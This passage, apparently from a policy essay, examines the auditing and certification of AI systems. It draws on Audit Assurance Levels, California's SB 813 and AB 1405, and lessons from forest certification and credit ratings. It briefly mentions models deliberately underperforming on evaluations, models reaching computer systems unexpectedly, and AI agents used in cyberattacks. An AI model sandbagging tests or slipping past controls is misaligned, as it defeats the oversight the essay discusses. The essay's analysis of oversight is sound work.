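A high AAL does not mean that a system is safe, because an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies begin to advertise their levels, buyers could easily mistake them for safety grades.

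The proposal includes a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, the auditor finds no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks after looking for three weeks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats the company's capability tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. The auditor confirms at AAL-3 that the company has hidden no training runs above an agreed size, and at AAL-4 that it has kept to agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities.

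At higher levels, the conclusions are less about the system and more about whether the company complied with a rule. This makes sense because an auditor can only be very confident about something definite. Whether a training run stayed within an agreed size limit is definite enough to check, but "safe" has no comparably definite meaning.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing AI systems. More access gives an auditor better evidence, but it does not supply the missing criteria. At AAL-2, for example, an auditor can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. But an auditor who had measured a model's hacking ability perfectly would still need a criterion for how much is acceptable.

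Brundage and colleagues want audits to use predefined criteria so that people can compare the results, but they also want auditors to be free to decide what counts as success or failure, so that companies cannot dictate the test. These aims can conflict, because two auditors who set their own pass marks could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards encourage box-ticking and that loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

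Auditors could register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they could not quietly lower the mark for a client whose model narrowly failed. Registration would have been useful in Pará, where a forest certifier's scores clustered suspiciously at the pass mark of 80. However, it would not help if the pass mark was wrong from the start.

Under this proposal, each audit conclusion would also list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically if one of them stopped being true, for instance because the company had changed the model. This is better than a certificate with a fixed term, because a company can alter an AI system within days of an audit.

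### Terms for evaluators

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate a private contract for each test. The public may not learn what the evaluator was allowed to see or publish, and sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote its AEF-1 standard to address this. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. The Forum recommends baseline terms for the contracts.

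These criteria apply to the evaluation rather than the system being evaluated, and they help readers judge a negative result. If a report discloses that the evaluator had four days and could not switch off the safeguards, "we found no dangerous capability" is much weaker evidence than the same finding after two months with full access. But an evaluator could meet the standard in full and still use a test that measures the wrong thing.

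In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the signatories mainly ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

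The request for several groups could protect independence and also let outsiders compare results. If three groups tested the same model with the same access and reported separately, outsiders could see how often they agreed, a comparison that forest certifiers never provided.

Governments have also begun to write guidance for evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The group, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now concentrates on the science of evaluation, which seems a sensible place to start because so few tests have been validated.

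### A board to oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a standing board to oversee AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI board would be a non-profit organisation that writes standards for auditors, accredits them, inspects their work and withdraws accreditation from bad ones. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the board could pay higher salaries than a government agency and, its proponents hope, revise its rules as fast as the industry changes.

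The board could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Until the board exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and charities to pay for independent analysis of audit quality, including how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would measure reliability directly.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, points out that financial auditors test a company's accounts against Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, which are detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. The PCAOB oversees the auditors but does not write these rules. A similar board for AI would oversee auditors who have no equivalent body of rules to apply.

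Evaluators told Fathom that they work out the criteria with each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she helps define "good" for a client "a hundred percent of the time". One client, a carmaker, worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her company had to devise a test. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, described the field as "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for what counts as sufficient testing or an adequate measure of safety.

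A test written for one car is useful to its maker. But if two carmakers each get a good result from different evaluators, nobody can compare the results. As the client, each carmaker also helps decide what counts as good, and will rarely suggest a criterion that its car would fail.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, already provides the structure for an audit. The standard separates the company responsible for the system from the party that measures it and the practitioner who gives the conclusion. The field still lacks the right content to put into that structure. This seems correct, and it suggests that a new board should prioritize commissioning and testing criteria, even if registering auditors is easier.

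### A certificate for management

Many companies are already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), certificate holders include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Some certificates cover only part of a company's AI operations.

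Private certifiers, not the International Organization for Standardization, audit the companies. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers since 2025, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution became the first certifier that the UK Accreditation Service accredited to this standard. The audits cover a company's management, and neither the company, its certifier, nor the accreditation body has to measure how the company's models behave.

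A company can therefore hold the certificate and still cause serious harm. OpenAI holds one, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026 over cyberattacks carried out by its AI agents. Even if the attorney general wins, the certificate could have been correct, because a company can assess a risk, record its decision to accept it, monitor the results and respond when something goes wrong, all as the standard requires.

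Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, notes that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent misuse of Claude, but considers it valuable to nervous corporate customers. It probably is, because a company with no one responsible for AI risk is a riskier choice than one with a working system for managing it. Bologa also calls the certificate AI's first global "trust mark", which may mislead customers. Anyone who trusts a company's products because of the mark is relying on a claim that the certifier never made.

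The US equivalent, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also concerns management. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it.

### Standards first or audits first

The European Union planned to have standards ready before companies had to prove compliance with its AI Act. The Act places legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, and European standards bodies were to write harmonised standards that turn those duties into technical requirements. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

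The first of the standards came late, in July 2026, according to CEPA. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for these systems to 2027 and 2028.

Without a recognised standard, a provider is not presumed to comply with the law. It can still try to show directly that it meets the legal requirements, but it bears more of the risk that a regulator will disagree. This may be harder for a small company than for a large one that can pay lawyers and engineers to argue its case, although the small company may also struggle with the cost of the standards. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, because the two overlap but are not interchangeable.

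In the United States, the auditors are coming first. Six companies have signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December 2026 they met officials to set dates for carrying it out, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
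| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The one-month gap between hiring the auditor and finishing the standards is a minor problem, since a new auditor would probably spend January planning anyway. The scope of the standards matters more. The auditor is supposed to monitor the safety of models, but the standards are for internal controls, including controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Because the controls are internal, each company may end up writing the criteria for its own audit.

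An auditor who starts work before the standards are written could help improve them. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards and then finds that the company meets them is partly judging its own work. The FSC ran the same risk when it allowed forest certifiers to advise their clients.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028. This leaves more than a year to develop criteria, far longer than the White House timetable allows but less time than thermometry or forestry took. In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

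While companies in Europe wait for rules, regulators cannot enforce the postponed duties. The American companies will have auditors within weeks, but without criteria, those auditors may struggle to justify an unfavourable conclusion. The European experience also suggests that waiting does not guarantee a threshold. After years of work, the first standard to appear under the AI Act covered quality management, probably the part experts could most easily agree on.

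### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of government-approved auditor called an independent verification organisation. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires companies to be audited.

AB 1405 resembles the rules for accountants. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their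 reports for at least ten years, describe their operating procedures, and refer to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST.

Legislators weakened one of the bill's safeguards. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), early versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit is over.

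The register also covers less than its name suggests, because the law applies to examinations of the internal controls needed for legal compliance. A test of whether a model can break into a company network does not obviously examine those controls, so some of the most important safety evaluations may fall outside the law.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), deals more directly with safety. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an organisation needs to qualify. The agency has to consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Once approved, it must report on its methods every year.

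The law therefore sets criteria for verifiers but leaves them to supply the criteria for AI systems. Two approved verifiers could test the same model with different benchmarks and pass marks. The agency may narrow these differences, because it must consult working groups on standards and publish its requirements. It must also publish a statement that doing so is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

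The bill originally gave certificates much more legal weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 version, which provided civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that an approved private body had certified. Under wording that legislators later struck out, a developer with a certificate was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators then turned to a state commission, which at one stage was to develop standards for assessing AI systems. They removed the commission as well in August 2026.

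Removing the legal protection was reasonable, since a certificate based on untested criteria is poor evidence that a developer took care. But eliminating the commission left no public body with a duty to write safety standards. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter" as relevant but not conclusive.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed even this version. In a letter to McNerney, it argued that the law does not require applicants to show that anyone has independently validated their methods, and has no meaningful test of whether their benchmarks are technically sound. State approval would still impress customers and courts. The group also objected that it is unclear who "identifies" a standard that a court might use.

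These are good objections, but in the same letter the alliance welcomes the removal of provisions for state safety standards, which might eventually have resolved some of them. It prefers international standards and companies' own risk management and impact assessments. But a company assessing its own system also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and it has a stronger motive than an outside auditor to choose a convenient answer.

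Newsom soon went further with an executive order on 18 September. It brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and convened four experts to recommend, among other things, whether California should set standards for an adequate audit.

Their report came out on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to license auditors and withdraw licences from those that lack independence or expertise.

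The experts have recommended that California write safety standards, which would restore a task that legislators deleted in August. The summary does not set a threshold for safety or define an adequate audit. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If the legislature makes testing compulsory before the state writes standards, approved verifiers will have to use their own.

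### Licensed verifiers and the lesson of credit ratings

The idea behind SB 813 came largely from Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. Fathom's full proposal goes further than the law. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private verifiers. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from a licensed verifier and would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

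Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Elected officials would decide how much harm is tolerable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Competition would give verifiers a reason to develop better tests, which a government agency might be slow to do. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023. Hadfield was later one of California's four experts.

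Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would compete to be fast, cheap and lenient. Scholl compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, but a strict one would have lost business at once, while any punishment for leniency was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

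He adds that customers may not correct the problem. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they will be inside if it burns. Someone who buys an AI system may prefer one with more features and fewer restrictions, since much of the harm would fall on other people. He also does not think technical facts can be kept out of politics, and gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested.

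Shopping among verifiers can get an unsafe system certified even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers use different tests, and each has a 20% chance of passing a particular unsafe system. If the developer may approach only one, the system has a 20% chance of getting a certificate. If the developer may try all five and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five applied the same criterion and always reached the same verdict, shopping would gain the developer nothing, although that verdict could still be wrong.

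This suggests that Scholl's objection is strongest where criteria are loosest. Fathom's proposal does call for standards, but the rest of the plan depends on the government being able to define the outcomes and on someone noticing when a verifier has failed to secure them. For frequent harms, such as wrong medical advice from AI assistants, a regulator could collect cases and compare verifiers within a year.

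This mechanism would hardly work for rare disasters. Suppose the government tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe per system per year, and a careless verifier has certified ten systems whose true risk is 5%. If the risks are independent, there is a 60% chance that none of the systems causes a catastrophe in the first year. The regulator would then have no bad outcome to use as evidence against the verifier, and the first clear evidence of failure might be a catastrophe. Credit ratings were easier to check because loans default often enough to compare default rates with the ratings.

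Fathom acknowledges that the field lacks shared rules on independence, accreditation and liability, and that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure what matters. It proposes minimum technical criteria for each type of use, with room for evaluators to do more. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial, and that accreditors are needed to hold all auditors to the same rules. Accreditation would probably catch a verifier that sold certificates openly. It would be less effective against one that sincerely used an easy test, because the accreditor would need a better test to show that the verifier's was too easy.

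A more direct response is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. California's experts recommend that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Scholl notes that reformers also discussed random assignment for credit ratings, but he argues that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive Fathom's verifiers to innovate. A regulator could preserve competition, though, by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up best when others repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. But the regulator would need a good way to judge their findings, which is difficult without validated criteria.

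### Payment and access

SB 813 allows a verifier to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for passing. A verifier could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, which was the main worry about forest certifiers whom applicants chose and paid.

Even AI evaluators who take no money from developers depend on them for access, because unreleased models sit on the developers' computers. Rif Saurous, who works at the non-profit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears similar concerns from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

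These statements show that evaluators feel the pressure, but not how often it changes a report. Evaluators have published some very unflattering findings about companies they work with. Omissions would be harder to detect, since the report would not show that an evaluator had left out an awkward test.

Several proposals would change who pays for audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an assessment fund paid for by the leading developers. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first money. Brundage and colleagues' proposal would require payment at AAL-3 to come from a source other than the audited company.

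A pool would make an evaluator's income depend less on any one company's results. But if the industry controlled the pool, evaluators might still hesitate to criticise practices that all the companies share. A pool also wouldn't stop a company from giving access only to the evaluators it likes.

State assignment could solve both problems if the law also obliged companies to give the assigned evaluator access. But according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, companies that commission an assessment only because the law requires one tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. A legal minimum is especially unhelpful when nobody has settled what an adequate assessment contains, because a company can then satisfy the law with almost any test an approved evaluator will sign.

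## Whether it is legitimate to certify without validated criteria

AI auditors may soon be where forest certifiers were after January 1999, with verdicts to give and no validated criteria. The simplest argument against issuing certificates in this position has three premises:

1. By issuing a certificate, a certifier asserts that a property is present and invites people to rely on the assertion.
2. Nobody should make such an assertion without evidence that separates cases where the property is present from cases where it is absent.
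3. A certifier without a validated criterion has no such evidence.

If all three premises are true, certifying without a validated criterion is illegitimate, even if the certificates are correct. A witness who swears to something she did not see does wrong even if it turns out to be true. But there are reasons to doubt each premise, and supporters of early certification argue that waiting also does harm.

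### What readers take a certificate to mean

A certifier can reject the first premise on the grounds that it vouches only for compliance with the stated requirements, so a buyer who concludes that the owls are safe has inferred something the certifier never claimed. This defence works if the buyer knows the requirements. A timber company's purchasing officer can look up the standard and see how little the auditor measured, but someone buying a shelf sees only a logo.

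Under US advertising rules, marketers must substantiate every environmental benefit that consumers could reasonably infer from a claim, according to Pink Sheet's *FTC Advises Against Unqualified "Green" Claims, Including Eco-Seals*, a trade-press report on the Federal Trade Commission's proposed guidance. In the commission's research, 61% of respondents assumed that a product described only as "green" contained recycled materials, 48% that its maker used renewable energy, and 45% that it was non-toxic.

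Those respondents were judging a word, not a seal, but the FTC gives similar advice about seals. It tells marketers not to use an environmental seal that doesn't clearly convey its basis, because people are likely to read such a seal as a claim of general environmental benefit. eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, which reproduces the guide, adds that using a certifier's seal may count as an endorsement. The guide addresses marketers, but a certifier that knows how buyers interpret its logo can hardly deny all responsibility for that interpretation.

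Even a true label can mislead. Counsell and Loraas describe a Norwegian case from 2002 about flooring with a surface of tropical hardwood over layers of pine or spruce. The seller correctly described it as 70% FSC-certified, but only the softwood underneath was certified. The company had apparently followed the FSC's rules, but the consumer ombudsman ruled that the label gave the impression that the tropical wood came from well-managed forests.

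The FSC also invited people to read a certificate as a claim about the forest itself. Its website promised buyers a "credible guarantee" that the product came from a well-managed forest, and Synnott uses the same phrase to say that certification guarantees managers are maintaining conservation values. A certifier working under that promise cannot easily claim that it only checked compliance with a document.

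It is less certain that people act on what they read. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that labels for AI systems raised trust in some research but do not always do so. They may work best for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2008 study in which labels had no effect, possibly because participants did not know what they meant, and a 2016 study in which seals on online shops increased trust. A label that nobody relies on does little harm, but sellers would have no reason to pay for it.

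The first premise is therefore true of a logo aimed at the public, at least when the logo works, but it may be false of a certificate that a specialist receives along with the requirements and the audit report.

### When expert judgement is enough

An ecologist with thirty years' experience in the same hills may recognise a declining forest at a glance without being able to say how. If such judgements are sound, a certifier could have good evidence without any written criteria.

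In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust judgements of this kind. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuition, while Klein had studied experts who use it well. To their surprise, they mostly agreed.

In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

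Intuition like this develops only if the situation contains reliable cues, whether or not the expert can name them, and the expert has had a chance to learn them. Learning them takes long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. The first row of this table comes from the article, and the others apply its conditions to certification.

| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | When does the expert learn the answer? |
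|---|---|---|
| A nurse judges that a baby has an infection | Yes | Soon, from a blood test |
| A forest auditor judges that a new road will wash into a stream | Probably | After heavy rain, if the auditor comes back |
| A forest auditor judges that a logging plan will leave enough tigers | Perhaps | After many years, if ever |
| An AI evaluator judges that a model can break into a test network | Yes | Within hours |
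| An AI evaluator judges that a model will behave well after release | Uncertain | Late, and only from incidents that somebody detects |

The same person can be an expert at one task and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and think is the rule. They cite a review by James Shanteau that found skill among grain inspectors, soil judges and test pilots but poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Financial auditors appeared on both lists. They may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe, and much worse with soft data, such as signs of fraud. Likewise, a forest auditor who is usually right about roads could be wrong about tigers, as may have happened at PT Diamond Raya.

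Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them and his predictions came true. A certifier faces a milder version of this problem if its only feedback on past verdicts is that clients renewed their contracts and nobody complained. It would get much the same feedback whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and would grow more confident either way.

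An assessor's sincere belief that a forest is well managed adds little to the evidence, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

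None of this refutes the second premise. People have reason to trust the nurses because their judgements agree with later blood tests, which is evidence that they can tell sick babies from healthy ones. The third premise needs amending, because a certifier without a validated criterion may still have a validated judge, or at least one who learned under the right conditions.

Such a judge would probably still do better with a written formula. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they removed the clinicians' inconsistency. A certifier could fit a formula to its best auditor's past verdicts in the same way. This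 would remove the effect of the auditor's bad days, but if the auditor had no skill, the formula would repeat the auditor's mistakes more consistently.

### Recognising failure but not success

An assessor may be able to recognize a badly managed forest without being able to recognize a well-managed one. Nobody needs a threshold to see that a manager who bulldozed a burial ground has failed to maintain its value. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to notice that something does not fit a familiar pattern as a sign of genuine expertise, so experienced assessors may well be good at spotting such failures. SmartWood similarly argued that trained assessors nearly always notice a fatal flaw.

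This is a sound objection to the third premise as it stands, because the certifier does have evidence. But the evidence justifies refusals much better than it justifies certificates. Suppose that 100 managers apply and 30 of their forests have the property. Another 40 forests are so bad that any assessor would refuse them. If the certifier passes the rest, it issues 60 certificates, of which 30 are deserved. That 50% is a real improvement on the 30% it would get by passing every applicant, but a certificate still doesn't guarantee that a forest has the property.

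To get the share up to 80%, the assessors would have to catch 63 of the 70 bad forests. They would also have no way of knowing whether they had, because the bad forests they missed would look the same in their files as the good ones.

These amendments narrow the argument against certifying. A certifier that puts a logo in front of the public needs a validated criterion or a judge there is good reason to trust. Without either, it may refuse applicants who plainly fail but should not certify the rest. Applicants could then fairly complain about paying for an examination they cannot pass.

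### Learning by doing

Supporters of early certification can accept much of this and still argue that certifiers must begin before their methods are mature. In early 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, asked experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices what makes certification work. According to its report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature. CDEI thought that voluntary AI schemes might not yet be developed enough to communicate trust, but it wanted people to consider whether encouraging them early would help them mature.

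Synnott's history of the FSC provides the best case for starting early. He describes a policy of "learning by doing", in which the FSC moved ahead without waiting for tested rules and solved problems on the way. He applies the phrase to the national groups that promoted the FSC and wrote its local standards, not to the rule on high conservation values. In his view, the groups would never have worked so quickly and enthusiastically if the FSC had tried to control every step, and nobody could have perfected the guidelines without practical experience. He does regret that the FSC didn't sign simple written agreements with its national representatives from the start, in 1995, which would have avoided several years of quarrels about who could speak for it.

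The FSC developed its accreditation system in a similar way. In early 1995 its staff visited forests in Indonesia, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and the United States that three certifiers had already certified. They studied how the certifiers worked, kept what was good and wrote rules to address the weaknesses. They could do this only because the certifiers had started work before those rules existed. When the Rainforest Alliance, which ran SmartWood, announced its programme in 1990, it acknowledged that there were no broadly accepted standards and judged forests by three criteria of its own.

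Chang's history of thermometry supports the same conclusion, but physicists could use a bad thermometer without promising anyone that it was accurate. Learning by doing justifies issuing certificates, and not just practice, only if certifiers learn something from issuing them that they could not learn otherwise.

### What certifiers learn from practice

A certifier could run trial audits instead. Its assessors would visit the same forests, apply the same draft criteria and debate the same vague terms, but would issue no certificates. They would discover most of the problems that certifiers reported to the FSC's advisory panel. If two teams visited each forest, the certifier would also learn how often assessors disagree, which certifiers almost never learn from real audits.

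Managers have less reason to pay for a trial audit or open their forests to one, because it cannot earn them a certificate, so somebody else has to bear the cost. Trials also show little about how people behave when a label is worth money. From 1988 Friends of the Earth in Britain distributed stickers for wood products that met its code of conduct. It withdrew the scheme after several years because it could not control the scheme rigorously enough to prevent abuse. A trial might not have revealed this problem, since few people would misuse a sticker that has no commercial value.

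A more serious objection to learning by doing is that certifiers learn only what somebody tells them. Businesses told the FSC very quickly when a rule was inconvenient. At first a product could carry the FSC label only if all the wood came from certified forests. In September 1995 Synnott visited a Scottish particleboard factory whose raw material came from hundreds of recycling schemes, thousands of forest properties and countless sawmills. The manager was willing to move towards certified wood only if he got some recognition on the way. Two years later the FSC changed the rule.

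Under the new policy, up to 75% of the fibre in a product could be recycled, and up to 30% of the rest could come from uncertified forests. A product could carry the label with as little as 17.5% of its fibre certified (70% of the remaining 25%). Synnott reports that this figure alarmed many people, but he defends it as an achievable target that spread the demand for good forestry to hundreds of companies.

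He may be right about that, but the feedback came from applicants. The factory manager could explain his problem in an afternoon, whereas the first good camera study of mammals in certified African forests took 25 years to appear. If the people running a scheme get prompt feedback from applicants and hardly any evidence from the forest, they will learn to write criteria that applicants can meet. Without measuring outcomes, they cannot tell whether the criteria have also improved.

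Early criteria also become hard to change. Synnott acknowledges that amending the FSC's principles is now difficult. A change must be a clear improvement, realistic and cost-effective, and a balanced majority of active members must accept it. The 17.5% minimum survived revisions of its parent policy in 1999 and 2000. When the FSC relaxed other parts of that policy in 1999, companies that had struggled to meet the old rules were annoyed to see competitors qualify more easily. Companies that have invested in meeting a criterion will often defend it, whether or not it works.

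Some inertia in certification criteria is useful because it stops applicants from weakening good rules, but it protects bad criteria just as much. It is therefore best to find out whether a criterion works before several hundred companies have paid to comply with it.

### No standard, no certificate

Counsell and Loraas took the opposite view to Synnott's and recommended that certifiers carry out no assessments in countries without a properly constituted national working group or a national or regional standard. In September 2002 the Rainforest Foundation asked the FSC's board to announce by 5 November that it would issue no new certificates unless assessors had used an approved standard. The foundation had received no formal reply by 7 November.

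Certifiers could not quietly bend such a rule for a client, because anyone can check whether a country has an approved standard. Local people would have a say in the criteria before any company benefited from them. Companies that wanted a certificate would have a reason to help finish the standard rather than to prefer that none existed. Counsell and Loraas considered the process in British Columbia exemplary, so they were asking for something that had already been achieved.

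However, the rule guarantees only that criteria are agreed, not that they are validated. The FSC's members voted for strict protection of intact forest landscapes and later discovered that they had meant different things by it. A national group can make the same mistake. The rule would usefully reduce arbitrary differences between certifiers, but it would not show that certified forests keep their species.

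Refusing to certify until criteria are validated could also mean a very long wait. The FSC set a national standard for Indonesia only in 2020, although a ban on certificates might have sped this up. When Indonesian and international groups asked for a moratorium on certification there in 2001, SmartWood replied that buyers' demand was already causing some logging companies to take certification seriously and that the opportunity might not last. It argued that without certificates there would be no well-managed concession to point to as an example, and campaigners would go back to boycotts.

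In April 2001, 144 Indonesian organisations called for a halt to certification, mainly because they thought certificates would legitimise a system in which the state gave companies concessions on land that communities regarded as their own, rather than because criteria were missing. SmartWood's answer did not really address this complaint, since a company might improve its logging in response to certification and still be on somebody else's land. The FSC's secretariat said it could not impose a moratorium, and referred to its obligations to certifiers and the certifiers' obligations to their clients, which shows how hard it is to stop once certificates and contracts exist.

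The fear of falling behind rivals was also common within the FSC. A management review in 2002 warned that a growing number of competing schemes were ready to overtake it. Counsell and Loraas replied that the FSC could never outgrow schemes backed by the timber industry and friendly governments. They argued that its only advantage was quality, and that relaxing its rules to keep up would encourage more rivals to try the same tactic.

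The FSC has since moved partway towards the critics' position by requiring approved local indicators. But by the time a scheme can adopt this rule, it may have grown large by issuing certificates that the rule would have forbidden.

### How often certificates must be right

Both sides make claims about costs and benefits, so it helps to write them down. Let *b* be the benefit of a deserved certificate and *c* the cost of an undeserved one, each compared with issuing no certificate. If a share *q* of certificates is deserved, the average result per certificate is

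*q*·*b* − (1 − *q*)·*c*

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). The more harmful a bad certificate is, the more accurate the certifier has to be.

| Cost of an undeserved certificate | Share of certificates that must be deserved |
|---|---|
| *b* | 50% |
| 4*b* | 80% |
| 20*b* | 95% |
| 1,000*b* | 99.9% |

An undeserved certificate for a plank might do a few times as much harm as a deserved one does good, because it rewards a bad manager, misleads the buyer and damages trust in other certificates. The last row may be more realistic for an AI system that could help attackers shut down a hospital.

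Suppose that *c* is 4*b*, so at least 80% of certificates must be deserved to avoid net harm. In the earlier example, a certifier that passed 450 of 1,000 applicants could not tell from its pass rate whether 53% or 94% of its certificates were deserved. If 53% were, the 240 deserved certificates bring a benefit of 240*b* and the 210 undeserved ones do harm of 840*b*, for a net harm of 600*b*. If 94% were, there is a net benefit of 325*b*.

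Certifying without knowing the accuracy is not automatically wrong, because people often have to act on their best estimate. If the certifier thought the two cases equally likely, it would expect to lose about 138*b*, so it should wait. If *c* were only 2*b*, it would expect to gain 98*b*, so it should go ahead. But someone has to make the estimate, and certifiers usually have an interest in making it high.

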